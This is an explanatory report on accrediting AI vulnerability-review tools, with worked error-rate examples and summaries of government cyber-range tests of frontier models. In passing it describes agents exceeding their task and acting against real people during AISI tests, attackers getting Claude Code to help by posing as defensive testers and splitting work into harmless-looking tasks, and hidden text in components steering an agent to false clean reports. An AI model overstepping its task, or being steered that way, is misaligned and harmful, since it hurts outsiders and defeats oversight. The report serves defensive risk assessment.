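# Accrediting Dual-Use AI Systems Where Errors Are Hard to Detect

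## What accreditation is, and why silent errors make it hard

Accreditation is a responsible official's formal decision that a system may operate for a stated use. The official who signs also accepts the residual risk, the risk that remains once every safeguard is in place. US agencies now mostly call this decision authorization, and the document that records it an authorization to operate (ATO). The practice developed around military and intelligence computers, in what engineers call high-assurance settings, where failure is so serious that officials demand strong evidence before they allow any use.

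Officials now face the same decision for artificial intelligence (AI), and tools that find weaknesses in software are among the hardest cases. These tools are dual-use, meaning the same capability can serve protection and attack. A list of exploitable flaws helps the software's owner repair them, but it also helps an intruder who obtains the list to break in. The tools also make silent errors, which are wrong outputs that produce no alarm, crash or complaint when they occur. For example, if a translation program drops the word "not" from a sentence, the result still reads well, and a reader who does not know the original language has no reason to doubt it.

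### Certifying a system, accrediting it, and accrediting the testers

Certification is an assessor's finding that a system meets stated requirements. The authorizing official uses the finding as evidence but is not bound by it, and may refuse a certified system because the site is too exposed, or accept one with known defects because the need is pressing. Loughry (2014), in *Security Test and Evaluation of Cross Domain Systems*, describes how certification and accreditation are divided for one class of military equipment. A certifier always tests a particular release of the product on specified hardware. An accreditor then has each installation tested again on site before approving it. Near-identical installations, such as those on destroyers of one class, can sometimes share an approval, but Loughry reports that this is uncommon.

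Laboratories need accreditation too, but in a different sense. A national accreditation body checks, usually against the international standard ISO/IEC 17025, that a laboratory is competent to run certain kinds of test. When a vendor advertises that an accredited laboratory tested its product, the buyer learns about the laboratory's competence, but not whether the product passed or whether it should be run on a given network.

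Military modellers use "accreditation" to mean an official's decision to approve a simulation for one specific purpose. Before that decision, they verify that the code does what the design describes and validate that the simulation matches the real world closely enough. A missile model accredited for estimating range is not accredited for estimating the chance of a hit, however good the code is. Naming the purpose suits AI systems well, because a model that is reliable at one task can be poor at a related task that looks the same to an outsider.

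### Who does what under the Risk Management Framework

Most US federal systems are authorized through the Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* sets out seven steps and assigns each task to a named role. The system owner buys, builds and runs the system. The control assessor tests its safeguards, called controls. The authorizing official is a senior manager, usually responsible for the budget or for the mission the system supports.

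| Step | What happens | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | The organization assigns roles, states how much risk it will tolerate and draws the boundary of the system | The head of the agency sets the risk tolerance; the authorizing official sets the boundary |
| Categorize | The owner rates the harm that would follow from a loss of the system or its information | The system owner rates; the authorizing official approves |
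| Select | The owner chooses controls and adapts them to the risk | The system owner proposes a plan; the authorizing official approves it |
| Implement | The controls go into place, and the owner records any departure from the plan | The system owner |
| Assess | The assessor tests whether the controls work as intended, and the owner makes first repairs | The authorizing official picks the assessor; the assessor tests and reports |
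| Authorize | The official weighs the evidence and approves or denies operation | The system owner assembles the package; the authorizing official decides |
| Monitor | Staff track changes, re-test controls and report on the state of the system | The system owner and security officer follow changes; the authorizing official decides whether a change needs a new authorization |

An organization using the framework for the first time normally takes the steps in this order. It may later return to any of them, for instance when the system gains a new function.

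The authorizing official receives a package containing the security plan, the assessor's report and a schedule for repairing known deficiencies. For each deficiency, the official either requires a repair or accepts the flaw as residual risk. Some residual risk always remains, and NIST allows only the authorizing official to accept it. A deputy may act for the official in everything except making the decision and signing it. The official also decides how independent the assessor must be. The official is responsible for considering risks to individuals, other organizations and the nation as well as to the agency, including the harm that a stolen dual-use tool could do to outsiders.

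Carroll (2026) explains in *Outpaced*, a study of how the US military approves software, that an authorization covers people, processes and technology working together in one system for one mission. The same software needs a separate authorization when it is used for a different mission with other staff and procedures. Carroll reports that program managers and vendors commonly believe another program's authorization covers theirs, and this misunderstanding adds to the notorious delays in US authorization. Contractors may carry out the assessment, but only the government can accept the risk.

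Under this rule, an AI model counts as two different systems for authorization if an experienced analyst reviews every result in one setting and nobody rereads its clean reports in another, even if the software is identical. Evidence from one can be reused for the other. Loughry records a working definition of this reuse from a 2011 government conference: an agency accepts another's documented tests and runs only the additional ones that its own view of the risk requires. It does not accept the other agency's authorization.

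### From the Orange Book to the present framework

In 1983 the Defense Department published its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book for the colour of its cover. Evaluators placed a product in one of four divisions, from D for minimal protection up to A. For the top class, the developer had to formally specify the design and show that it obeyed a mathematical model of the security policy. Canada and several European governments wrote their own criteria, and in the 1990s the sponsors merged the schemes into the Common Criteria, now an international standard. Under this standard, the vendor states the security claims the product should meet, a laboratory checks them, and the certificate's level reflects how deeply the laboratory examined the product. The Common Criteria separate what a product must do from the evidence that its developer built it with care.

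Both schemes certified products, but somebody still had to decide whether to approve each use. That decision was hardest for cross-domain systems, which pass data between networks of different classification. Security policy normally keeps such networks apart, but cross-domain systems make deliberate, controlled exceptions because a secret picture of a battlefield is of little use if allies and forward units can't see any of it. The simplest kind is a data diode, which carries data in only one direction. More complex systems examine each message and remove anything the receiving side isn't allowed to see.

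Until the early 1990s a person did this work, reading a message from one network, throwing a switch and retyping it into the other, sometimes with changes. Loughry recounts that this arrangement could not keep up with events in the first Gulf War, so commanders broke the rules by connecting separate networks, and some secrets leaked. That experience led to the first automated device, Radiant Mercury. Nobody had entrusted a release decision to a machine before, and its certifiers tested it extremely carefully. Despite its age, the precedent is close to present AI cases because a machine took over a judgement that a trained reader used to make.

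Certification may depend on more than the product. Loughry follows two versions of a cross-domain product that had been used successfully for nearly twenty years. One failed a Common Criteria evaluation, under rules its developer had never worked with, and the other passed under the Defense Department's own scheme. Two cases from a single product line are weak evidence for a general rule, and Loughry relied on records from the defence contractor Lockheed Martin. Still, they are a reason not to treat a certification result, pass or fail, as proof of a system's quality.

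The process used to be called certification and accreditation. Loughry reports that officials came to prefer "assessment and authorization" because the old phrase suggested something final and led people to think they could simply move an accredited system somewhere else. By 2009, NIST was showing the Risk Management Framework as a chart of six steps. *Unpacking the Authority to Operate (ATO) Process* (Porchia and Finkenstadt, 2025) dates the framework's adoption as the federal standard to 2010. In December 2018, the current text of the framework replaced NIST's *Guide for Applying the Risk Management Framework to Federal Information Systems* and added a Prepare step before the other six.

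The framework's standing inside the military is less settled. The Department of War (2025), as the Defense Department now calls itself, announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct with five phases: design, build, test, onboard and operations. It criticised the "previous" framework for static checklists and manual work, and MeriTalk's *DOD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* reported outright that the new construct replaces it. Yet Carroll, writing almost a year later, still treats the Risk Management Framework as the governing process. These accounts don't make clear how far daily practice has changed. Both versions keep the authorization to operate, but the new construct puts more weight on continuous monitoring, which matters a good deal for errors that monitoring cannot detect.

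### What conventional accreditation relies on

All these schemes rely on four assumptions about the system under review: it has a specification, its code can be traced back to that specification, it behaves the same way each time, and somebody notices when it fails. A learned model, a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote, meets some of these assumptions better than others.

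The most important thing a learned model lacks, compared with a cross-domain system, is a formal specification. Cross-domain developers begin with formal requirements, and their testers compare each result with an expected one and report every deviation as a finding. This works because someone can write down the right answer beforehand, such as the only values a given field in a message may hold. Nobody can write such a rule for whether a component contains an exploitable flaw. If a complete rule existed, an ordinary program could apply it and there would be little need for a learned model. The developer of a learned model can state the task and supply examples, but the examples have to stand in for a specification that covers every input.

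Learned models also lack traceability. Loughry describes acceptance tests that follow each requirement through the specification and design to the working function, and reviewers of conventional code can read the lines that implement it. A learned model is a very large set of numbers adjusted together during training, and no identifiable part of it corresponds to a requirement. Assessors can still inspect the ordinary software around the model, which controls its access to files and records its actions. They can therefore say a great deal about what the model can access, but much less about why it reached a particular answer.

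Repeatability partly survives, because an operator can freeze a model and its settings and get much the same output from the same input. Conventional certifiers insist on this, sometimes to a degree that looks absurd from outside. Loughry reports a case in which a manufacturer changed the metal in a processor from aluminium to copper and the certified operating system would not run on the new chip, which contributed to an aircraft carrier's wait of almost seventeen months for its new cross-domain system. Freezing a learned model is less useful to testers, however. They can read ordinary code to find where it branches and test each side, but nothing in a learned model's design marks where a small change in the wording or layout of the input may alter the answer.

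Everything after approval depends on the assumption that failures will be visible. Designers of conventional systems often make sure that they are. For example, cross-domain devices are commonly required to shut down when the audit log is full, so that they never run unrecorded. Conventional systems also make silent errors, as when a message filter lets a secret place name through without setting off an alarm. Some of the most threatened installations prevent such errors by using devices too simple to make them. Loughry describes links that consist of a single strand of optical fibre with no return path. A tool whose whole value lies in handling unfamiliar and varied material cannot be made that simple.

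In a hypothetical example, a review agent examines software components on an isolated government network and catches 90 of the 100 flawed ones it reviews in a year. The other ten get the same clean report as sound components and stay in service, and no one complains because no one yet knows they are flawed. An error in which a detector passes something it should have flagged is called a miss.

Missed flaws weaken the framework at the points where it normally corrects itself. The assessor can list only the deficiencies that testing uncovers, so the largest part of the residual risk that the authorizing official accepts may be missing from the list. According to Porchia and Finkenstadt, Air Force authorizations last until a major change, a new threat or the three-year limit. For most systems, three years without a reported problem would count in favour of renewal. They count for very little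 with the review agent, because an agent that misses nothing and an agent that misses ten flaws a year can have the same record until an attacker finds a missed flaw.

Assessors also don't usually measure how often an AI reviewer is wrong, which the authorizing official needs to know. They assess controls, which are safeguards for security and privacy such as access restrictions and logging. A system can pass on every control and still give wrong answers about the software it reviews. NIST allows the official to ask for additional information in the package, and for an AI reviewer the official has to ask for evidence of its error rate.

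## Defining the use, the boundary and what counts as an error

An error rate applies only to a particular use. Before testers can measure one, the system owner has to write down what the tool is for, who will act on its output and which outputs count as wrong. If the owner doesn't, testers will measure whatever is easiest to measure, and the authorizing official may approve something the tests didn't measure.

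### Writing the statement

Aviation offers a detailed model for such a statement. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU, issued guidance on machine learning, its *Concept Paper*, in March 2024. EASA expects an applicant to list the system's users, with their roles, their training and each user's goals in using it. The applicant then writes a concept of operations, which describes how the work divides between people and machine, and states the conditions the system has to cope with. EASA wants this precision because developers cannot collect representative data for training or testing until they know what the model will meet in service.

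The invented review agent, which reviews 20,000 software components a year, can show what a statement looks like. Its owner might submit this:

| Item | Entry for the review agent |
|---|---|
| Task | Report whether each component in service contains an exploitable flaw |
| Users | Trained analysts on the network's security staff; nobody else receives the reports |
| Data | The code and installed settings of each component; no personal files or messages |
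| Permitted actions | Read code, run it in a closed test area and write a report; never change or remove a component |
| Model version | One named and frozen version, with its instructions and settings |
| Surrounding software | The programs that supply components, limit access, store reports and log actions |
| People and procedure | An analyst checks every alarm; nobody re-examines components that the agent passes |
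| Excluded uses | Approving new software before purchase; reviewing other networks |

The last entry follows *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026), which advises authorities to ask applicants what the system should not be used for. The entry on people matters as much as the one on the model, because an authorization covers both. EU rules for air traffic services likewise treat procedures, staff and equipment together as one functional system.

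"An analyst checks every alarm" is still too vague, because the analyst might reproduce the flaw or might only read the agent's explanation and find it plausible. A contributor to The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues that organizations should specify what a human reviewer should verify and which decisions they can never fully delegate to the tool.

EASA also wants the applicant to describe situations in which the system performs worse than expected. For the review agent, one such situation is a component it cannot finish reading because the file is encrypted or too large. The statement should require a separate "not reviewed" result for these cases. Otherwise the agent might issue a clean report on a component it has not fully examined.

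Finally, testers must be able to check what the owner promises. *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a Defense Department guidebook on testing during development, distinguishes a requirement that is testable in principle from one for which testers can build a workable test program. Testers cannot check a promise to "find every exploitable flaw" because nobody has a complete list of the flaws. They could instead check a weaker promise, such as "flag at least nine in ten of these components, whose flaws analysts have already confirmed."

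### A year of results from the review agent

In the invented example, the agent catches 90 of the 100 flawed components. It also wrongly flags 2% of the 19,900 sound ones, which makes 398 false alarms.

| | Flawed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent raises an alarm | 90 | 398 | 488 |
| Agent passes the component | 10 | 19,502 | 19,512 |
| Total | 100 | 19,900 | 20,000 |

Only 90 of the 488 alarms, or 18%, are real, because sound components outnumber flawed ones by 199 to 1 and even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. An analyst working through the alarms would still open only between five and six components to find one flaw, compared with about 200 when picking at random.

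Of the 19,512 components that the agent passes, 10 are flawed, or about 1 in 1,950. Before the review, the chance of a flaw was 1 in 200. A clean report therefore makes a flaw about ten times less likely, which is useful but far from proof that the component is sound.

Overall accuracy is a bad way to summarize these results. The agent gives the right answer on 19,592 components, or 98%. A program that passed every component without reading it would be right on 19,900, or 99.5%, but would find nothing. The statement should therefore set separate limits for misses and false alarms.

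In real use, the office could fill in only the first row of this table, by checking the alarms. The split of the 19,512 passed components is known only because the example is invented.

### Why a new mission needs a new decision

Suppose another agency wants the same agent to review software from little-known suppliers, where one component in 20 is flawed. If the agent keeps the same error rates on 20,000 components, it will catch 900 flawed ones, miss 100 and raise 380 false alarms. About 70% of its alarms will now be real, so analysts will trust it more. But one in 187 of the components it passes will be flawed, about ten times the proportion on the old network. An official's acceptance of ten missed flaws a year on the old network doesn't cover a hundred on the new one. The agent's error rates would probably change as well, because it would be reading unfamiliar code.

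US defence guidance supports a fresh review of each use, though it treats the model and the system around it differently. The *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025) requires an authorization to operate for the infrastructure layer, meaning the computers and software that host and guard the model, but not for the model itself. Assessors examine the model through a lighter procedure called Assess Only, and the system's authorization package includes their findings along with the model's source, training background and test results. Adding a model to an approved system usually needs no new authorization, but the authorizing official makes the final decision, and DoD expects a new authorization if the risk changes.

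DoD also wants developers to store models in a secure catalogue, where staff on other missions can find them and adapt them to new tasks. Evidence can be shared too, but a reviewer must first check that it meets the requirements and security objectives of the new use. In the example above, tests on the old network's components would be weak evidence about the suppliers' code.

The boundary matters even when the mission stays the same. If an AI system exchanges information with systems outside its boundary, DoD requires a written agreement on what it will do there. One purpose is to keep the other system's defenders from mistaking its activity for an attack, as they easily could with an agent that searches software for weaknesses.

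### What the US guidance leaves open

The DoD guide covers cybersecurity, and DoD acknowledges that there is no single answer to what cybersecurity evidence is sufficient. The guide leaves model performance requirements to other offices and documents. DoD expects its chief AI office and the system owners to set performance thresholds, and it says authorizing officials "are not responsible for model performance", although performance figures should inform their decisions.

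That division of responsibility is a poor fit for the review agent, though it may suit an AI system that drafts routine letters. Ten missed flaws are a security risk to the network, whichever office is responsible for the performance figures. The authorization package should therefore include the highest miss rate the mission can tolerate and the evidence that the agent stays below it.

NIST is preparing more specific guidance as overlays, which are sets of security controls adapted to a particular kind of system. The planned overlays cover generative and predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and developers. NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2025), records that the agency renamed the project on 20 October 2026. An executive order of 29 September had told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".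 At the time of the renaming, the page still offered only a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline from January 2026.

The outline covers predictive AI, with sample controls such as least privilege, which gives each user and program only the access it needs. NIST (2026) planned to publish the first public drafts by the end of the quarter that ended in June, the third of fiscal year 2026. The volume on agents comes last in the series, which NIST expects to finish in 2027 if it has the resources. The owner of a review agent therefore cannot yet rely on an overlay written for agents.

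NIST also assumes, for now, that a failure of the AI system would cause moderate harm. This assumption fits a high-assurance setting poorly, and NIST has said it may revisit it. A more basic problem is that the overlays aim to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, and a report that finds no fault in a flawed component can meet all three aims.

One of NIST's examples shows how a silent error can go uncorrected. An organization uses a model to screen job applicants and updates it after interviews and hires. If the model wrongly rejects a good candidate, the organization never interviews that person and so has no result it could use to correct the model. NIST's other example, a model that predicts equipment failures, is easier to correct because a failure the model misses eventually shows up as a breakdown.

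### How demands rise with authority

EASA classifies AI systems into levels of authority, which can be used to decide how much evidence to demand. It defines authority as the ability to make decisions without needing the other party's approval. The right-hand column gives examples of each level for the review agent.

| EASA level | What the system does | The user's authority | The review agent at this level |
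|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps people gather or analyse information | Full | Ranks components by how suspicious they look |
| 1B | Helps people choose what to do | Full | Recommends a repair, and an analyst decides |
| 2A | Decides and acts, but the user can check every decision and stop every action | Full | Isolates a component, and an analyst can reverse it |
| 2B | Decides and acts with some independence while the user supervises | Partial | Isolates components on its own while an analyst watches |
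| 3A | Decides and acts alone, but the user can override it after an alert | Limited | Runs alone until an alert calls an analyst |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no user involved | None | Runs with no analyst |

If several levels could apply, or the applicant is unsure which one does, the applicant chooses the highest. The level stays fixed even if people supervise more closely on some days than others.

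For the review agent, a sensible owner would ask for more evidence at each stage. If the agent only ranks components, the owner needs evidence that its ranking beats the order analysts use now. Once it makes recommendations, the owner also needs measured rates of misses and false alarms. If it isolates components, the owner needs tests showing that analysts can notice and reverse a wrong action before it does harm. If no analyst is present, the technical safeguards have to detect and reverse the action in time on their own. At Level 3A, the person steps in only after an alert, and a missed problem doesn't trigger one.

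The levels have a weakness when applied to tools that search. EASA keeps a system at Level 1B even if it shows the user only some of the available options. The user has full authority over what appears on the screen but cannot choose an option the system left out. Likewise, the review agent's owner could argue that analysts keep full authority because they can open any of the 19,512 clean reports. In practice nobody opens them, so the agent's answer determines whether the component gets any further attention.

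EASA's 2026 conference paper considers reliance as well as authority, and proposes that the assurance effort should match both the safety risk and how far people rely on the system. A tool may need no qualification of its own if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs, but it does need qualification if people rely on an unverified output in safety-related work. By this test, the review agent's alarms need less evidence than its clean reports. EASA also recommends asking whether the expected human role is realistic. It is unrealistic to expect people to reread 19,512 clean reports.

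EASA has not yet turned the levels into binding rules. In November 2025 it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. Comments closed in March 2026, and by September EASA had not published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general rules to individual fields of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) also released a draft of the next concept paper, which extends to Level 3, and took comments until 12 August.

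In Halldale's trade article *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that its proposal would at first limit how critical an AI system's function may be, and would not let safety-related systems keep learning in service. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants tighter limits and warns against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. The difference matters most at Level 2, where EASA would let a system decide and act under supervision.

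### Defining an error when experts disagree

Two experts can disagree about whether the same component has an "exploitable flaw." One may count a weakness in code that the network never runs, or one that only an administrator could exploit, while the other does not. Written criteria should settle such cases before the test. For the review agent, they might define an exploitable flaw as a weakness that lets a person with an ordinary account read, alter or stop something without permission, with the component set up as it is on this network.

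The criteria also need a unit of counting. The table above counts components, so the agent scores a catch if it finds only one of two flaws in a component, even though the other remains after the analyst repairs the first. The agent also scores a catch if it flags a flawed component for the wrong reason, but an analyst who finds that reason baseless may dismiss the alarm. If the owner wants to know which flaws remain on the network, testers should count individual flaws and give credit only when the agent's description leads to the right repair.

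At least two experts should then judge the same components without seeing each other's answers or the agent's. Simple percentage agreement can mislead when most components are sound. Suppose two analysts judge 200 components, chosen to include many suspicious ones. Each calls 20 flawed, but both flag only 12 of the same components. They also agree that 172 are sound, so they agree on 184 out of 200, or 92%.

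Much of that agreement could arise by chance. If each had picked 20 components at random, they would be expected to agree 82% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these analysts agree only moderately. Kappa also depends on how common flaws are in the sample, so the owner should report the underlying counts with it.

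This disagreement can change the agent's score. Of the 28 components that at least one analyst called flawed, both agreed on 12. An agent that flagged only those 12 would catch 100% of the flaws if the definition required both analysts to agree, but 43% if one analyst were enough.

A low kappa is a reason to rewrite the criteria and repeat the exercise on fresh components. If the experts still disagree, the owner can narrow the task to kinds of flaw they judge consistently. A third expert could decide the remaining disputes after reading both analysts' reasons, again without seeing the agent's answer. A working attack proves that a flaw exists, but a failed attempt does not show that the component is sound. In a high-assurance setting, the owner can reasonably count unresolved cases as flawed, because a missed flaw usually does more harm than an unnecessary check. The owner should fix this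 rule before the test, when nobody knows which choice would favour the agent, and should report how many cases the rule decided. Even settled answers can be wrong, which limits what any test can prove.

### Errors of disclosure

An accurate output can still be an error if it gives a reader protected information. Suppose the review agent writes a monthly summary for the maintenance office. The office is allowed to know which components await repair, when each repair will happen and which services use each component. Together, these facts may reveal that a particular service will be open to attack until a certain date, which the network's owner may want only a few people to know.

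Some disclosures happen because the tool can read files that its user cannot. A contributor to The Cipher Brief warns that a summary of those files may expose relationships or operational details that the user has no right to see. Limiting the tool to files its user is allowed to open prevents this, but it does not help the maintenance office, which is allowed to read each fact in the summary separately.

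DoD asks teams to consider this risk of aggregation in their data security plans, with input from cybersecurity staff, data scientists, data owners and the authorities who classify information. It also recommends reviewing an AI system's outputs, at least at each reauthorization, in case they call for a higher security category than the system's owner first chose.

For the review agent, the error definition should list protected conclusions as well as protected facts. A filter for forbidden words would pass the monthly summary, which contains none. A better test is to give the summary to someone who knows what the maintenance office knows and see whether they can work out a protected conclusion. The same summary may be harmless when the network's own analysts read it but a disclosure error when a contractor receives it, so the statement has to name who may read each kind of report.

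## Weighing what the tool gives defenders against what it gives attackers

The better the hypothetical review agent does its job, the more an intruder gains by reading its reports. The authorizing official therefore has to weigh the tool's value to the network's defenders against its potential value to an attacker. That attacker might be a permitted user who misuses the tool, or an outsider who steals it or its findings. An attacker might also corrupt the tool's answers through the material it reads or the companies that supply its parts.

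### Misuse, theft and corrupted answers

| Danger | How it could happen with the review agent | Useful safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | An analyst has the agent build an attack on another agency's system | Limits on permitted tasks; logs that a second person reads |
| Theft of the tool | A contractor copies the model and its instructions | Encrypted storage; very few people with the right to copy |
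| Theft of the findings | An intruder copies the list of flaws awaiting repair | Fast repairs; few readers |
| Corruption through inputs | A supplier hides text in a component that steers the agent towards a clean report | Tests with hostile inputs; a different kind of check on exposed components |
| Corruption through the supply chain | Someone alters the training data before the model is delivered | Records of where the model and data came from |

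Misuse is hard to recognize because it can look like ordinary work. The security company Irregular explains in *Navigating Dual-Use* that a question about exploiting a memory error may come from a security researcher or from a hostile hacking group. The review agent is allowed to run code in a closed test area, and the surest proof of a flaw is a working attack, so an analyst who asks for one may be doing what the job requires. Logs help only if someone other than the analyst reads them and knows what the attack was for.

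A thief who copies the model gains a general ability to search software, without the model's original limits and logs. This matters less if the thief can download a comparable model anyway. Stealing the findings would give the thief information about software on an isolated network that outsiders can't otherwise examine. On 2 December 2026, US agencies confirmed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of cryptography now in use, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat but did not name the affected systems, seemingly out of a similar concern about exposing findings.

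An attacker who corrupts the tool wants it to make a specific error that goes unnoticed. The agent only has to approve one particular component that it would otherwise catch. The number it catches each year would then fall from 90 to 89, which looks like ordinary variation. Isolating the network gives little protection against this because the components come from outside, and a supplier could even plant the behaviour in the model itself.

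NIST's preliminary draft Cyber AI Profile, which Mondaq dates to 16 December 2025, covers both these dangers and the gains. It has three overlapping focus areas. "Secure" covers protecting an organization's own AI systems, "Defend" covers using AI to improve cybersecurity, and "Thwart" covers resisting attackers who use AI. NIST urges organizations to check the origin and integrity of training and input data as rigorously as they check software and hardware. It also wants a named person to be responsible for an AI system's actions. NIST took comments on the draft until 30 January 2026.

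For the review agent, theft, corruption and access by staff belong mainly under Secure, and the 90 flaws it finds belong under Defend. Thwart matters whether or not the official approves the agent, because outsiders would still have their own AI. Refusing approval would remove only the dangers of running the agent and the benefit of the flaws it finds. The official should therefore estimate what attackers can already do and ask how much the agent would add to it.

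### What models achieve in simulated attacks

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models, has published detailed measurements from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One range, The Last Ones, involves a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours.

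In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to finish the test, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon finished in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported scores of 3 for GPT-5.5 and 6 for a newer version of Mythos Preview. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had solved before.

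| Reported | Model | Range | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
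| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The spring tests were easier than a real attack because the models started with access to the network, nobody defended it, and the models were not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, but that the tests could not show whether it could attack well-defended ones. However, AISI also capped how much text each model could process per attempt, and expected better results with a higher cap.

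A tool that succeeds three times in ten can still be useful to an attacker, who can try again. If each attempt had a 30% chance of success and the attempts were independent, five attempts would produce at least one success 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). On a defended network, however, each failure gives the defenders another chance to notice the attack.

Zero Energy was AISI's attempt to address some of these limits. The simulated company has separate corporate, management and research domains, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automated protection on its machines. Its builders did not plant a route for attackers to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both models succeeded in every completed run. The typical successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack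 AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

The test conditions limit what the result shows. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, no people responded to the attack, and one important Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected internal services directly, although AISI had meant them to break into the network's outward-facing machines first. AISI plans to correct this and to test starting positions inside and outside the network separately, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

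AISI also warned that Zero Energy is unusual because it has no cloud services. This makes the test less relevant to most companies but more relevant to an isolated government network, which also has none. The router error matters more for such a network, because getting in is the hardest part of attacking it. The test is therefore better evidence of what an intruder could do once inside than of whether an intruder could get in.

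Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, said the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks unaided. He advised treating any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, according to Help Net Security. The threat assessment in an authorization package can easily become outdated before a three-year authorization expires.

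In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. If task length doubled every 4.7 months, it would double more than seven times during a three-year authorization. AISI warns that this trend is not a forecast, and its estimates for long tasks are based on only six tasks of eight hours or more.

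OpenAI's ratings of its own models' cyber capability have risen too. According to the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, OpenAI treated that model as High in February 2026 as a precaution. About seven months later, in *Path to Astra*, it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at Critical, the level above High. A developer's rating of its own product is weaker evidence than an outside test, but a Critical rating is a good reason to demand stronger protection against theft. The rating does not measure how many flaws a review agent built on the model would miss.

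AISI sees attack skill increasingly as a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If so, a buyer can't avoid that skill by choosing a model whose developer never trained it to attack. An agency that wants to measure its agent's attack skill also needs a secure place to do so. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after agents went beyond their task and acted against real people, and it resumed most of its testing only after tightening its controls, as its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains.

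### Attackers find out sooner when the tool is wrong

Attackers already use these tools. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about thirty organizations, and had succeeded in a few cases. The group split the attack into harmless-looking tasks and told the model it was running defensive tests for a security firm. More recently, separate AI-assisted attacks targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

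In the 2025 campaign, the model sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that did not work. This hardly protects the victims, because an attacker can test a password by trying it. Attackers discover most wrong answers the same way, when the next step fails. In Zero Energy, the models formed hypotheses and designed experiments to check them. A defender who receives a clean report on a flawed component gets no similar signal that the report is wrong.

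A miss also matters less to an attacker, who needs only one flaw that works, than to a defender, who has to worry about every flaw that remains. After the defenders repair the 90 flaws the review agent found, ten are left. An attacker might then run a stolen copy of the agent on the same components. The copy will miss the same ten if its misses come from fixed blind spots, but it will find about nine of them if each run has a fresh 90% chance of catching each flaw. The defenders could reduce that risk by running the agent again first, but a second run would not help against a newer model with different blind spots.

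Defenders have the advantage of going first. They have the source code and the installed settings, and they can repair what they find. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that in April 2026, Mythos Preview identified thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers. These are flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't repaired. The count is impressive, but it comes without a false-alarm rate, so it doesn't show how much checking each real flaw required.

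The time needed to check a tool's alarms can determine whether the tool is worth having. Suppose an analyst needs half a day for each of the review agent's 488 alarms. Checking them all would take 244 working days a year, or about 2.7 days for each real flaw. If the agent wrongly flagged 20% of sound components instead of 2%, it would find the same number of real flaws but raise 3,980 false alarms, and each real flaw would take about 23 days. An official who reads a vendor's count of discovered flaws should therefore ask how many reports people rejected and who rejected them.

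### Known flaws waiting for repair

The finds protect the network only after somebody repairs them. Until then, the office holds a list of confirmed weaknesses, and the average length of that list depends on how quickly repairs happen:

average number of open findings = findings per year × days to repair ÷ 365

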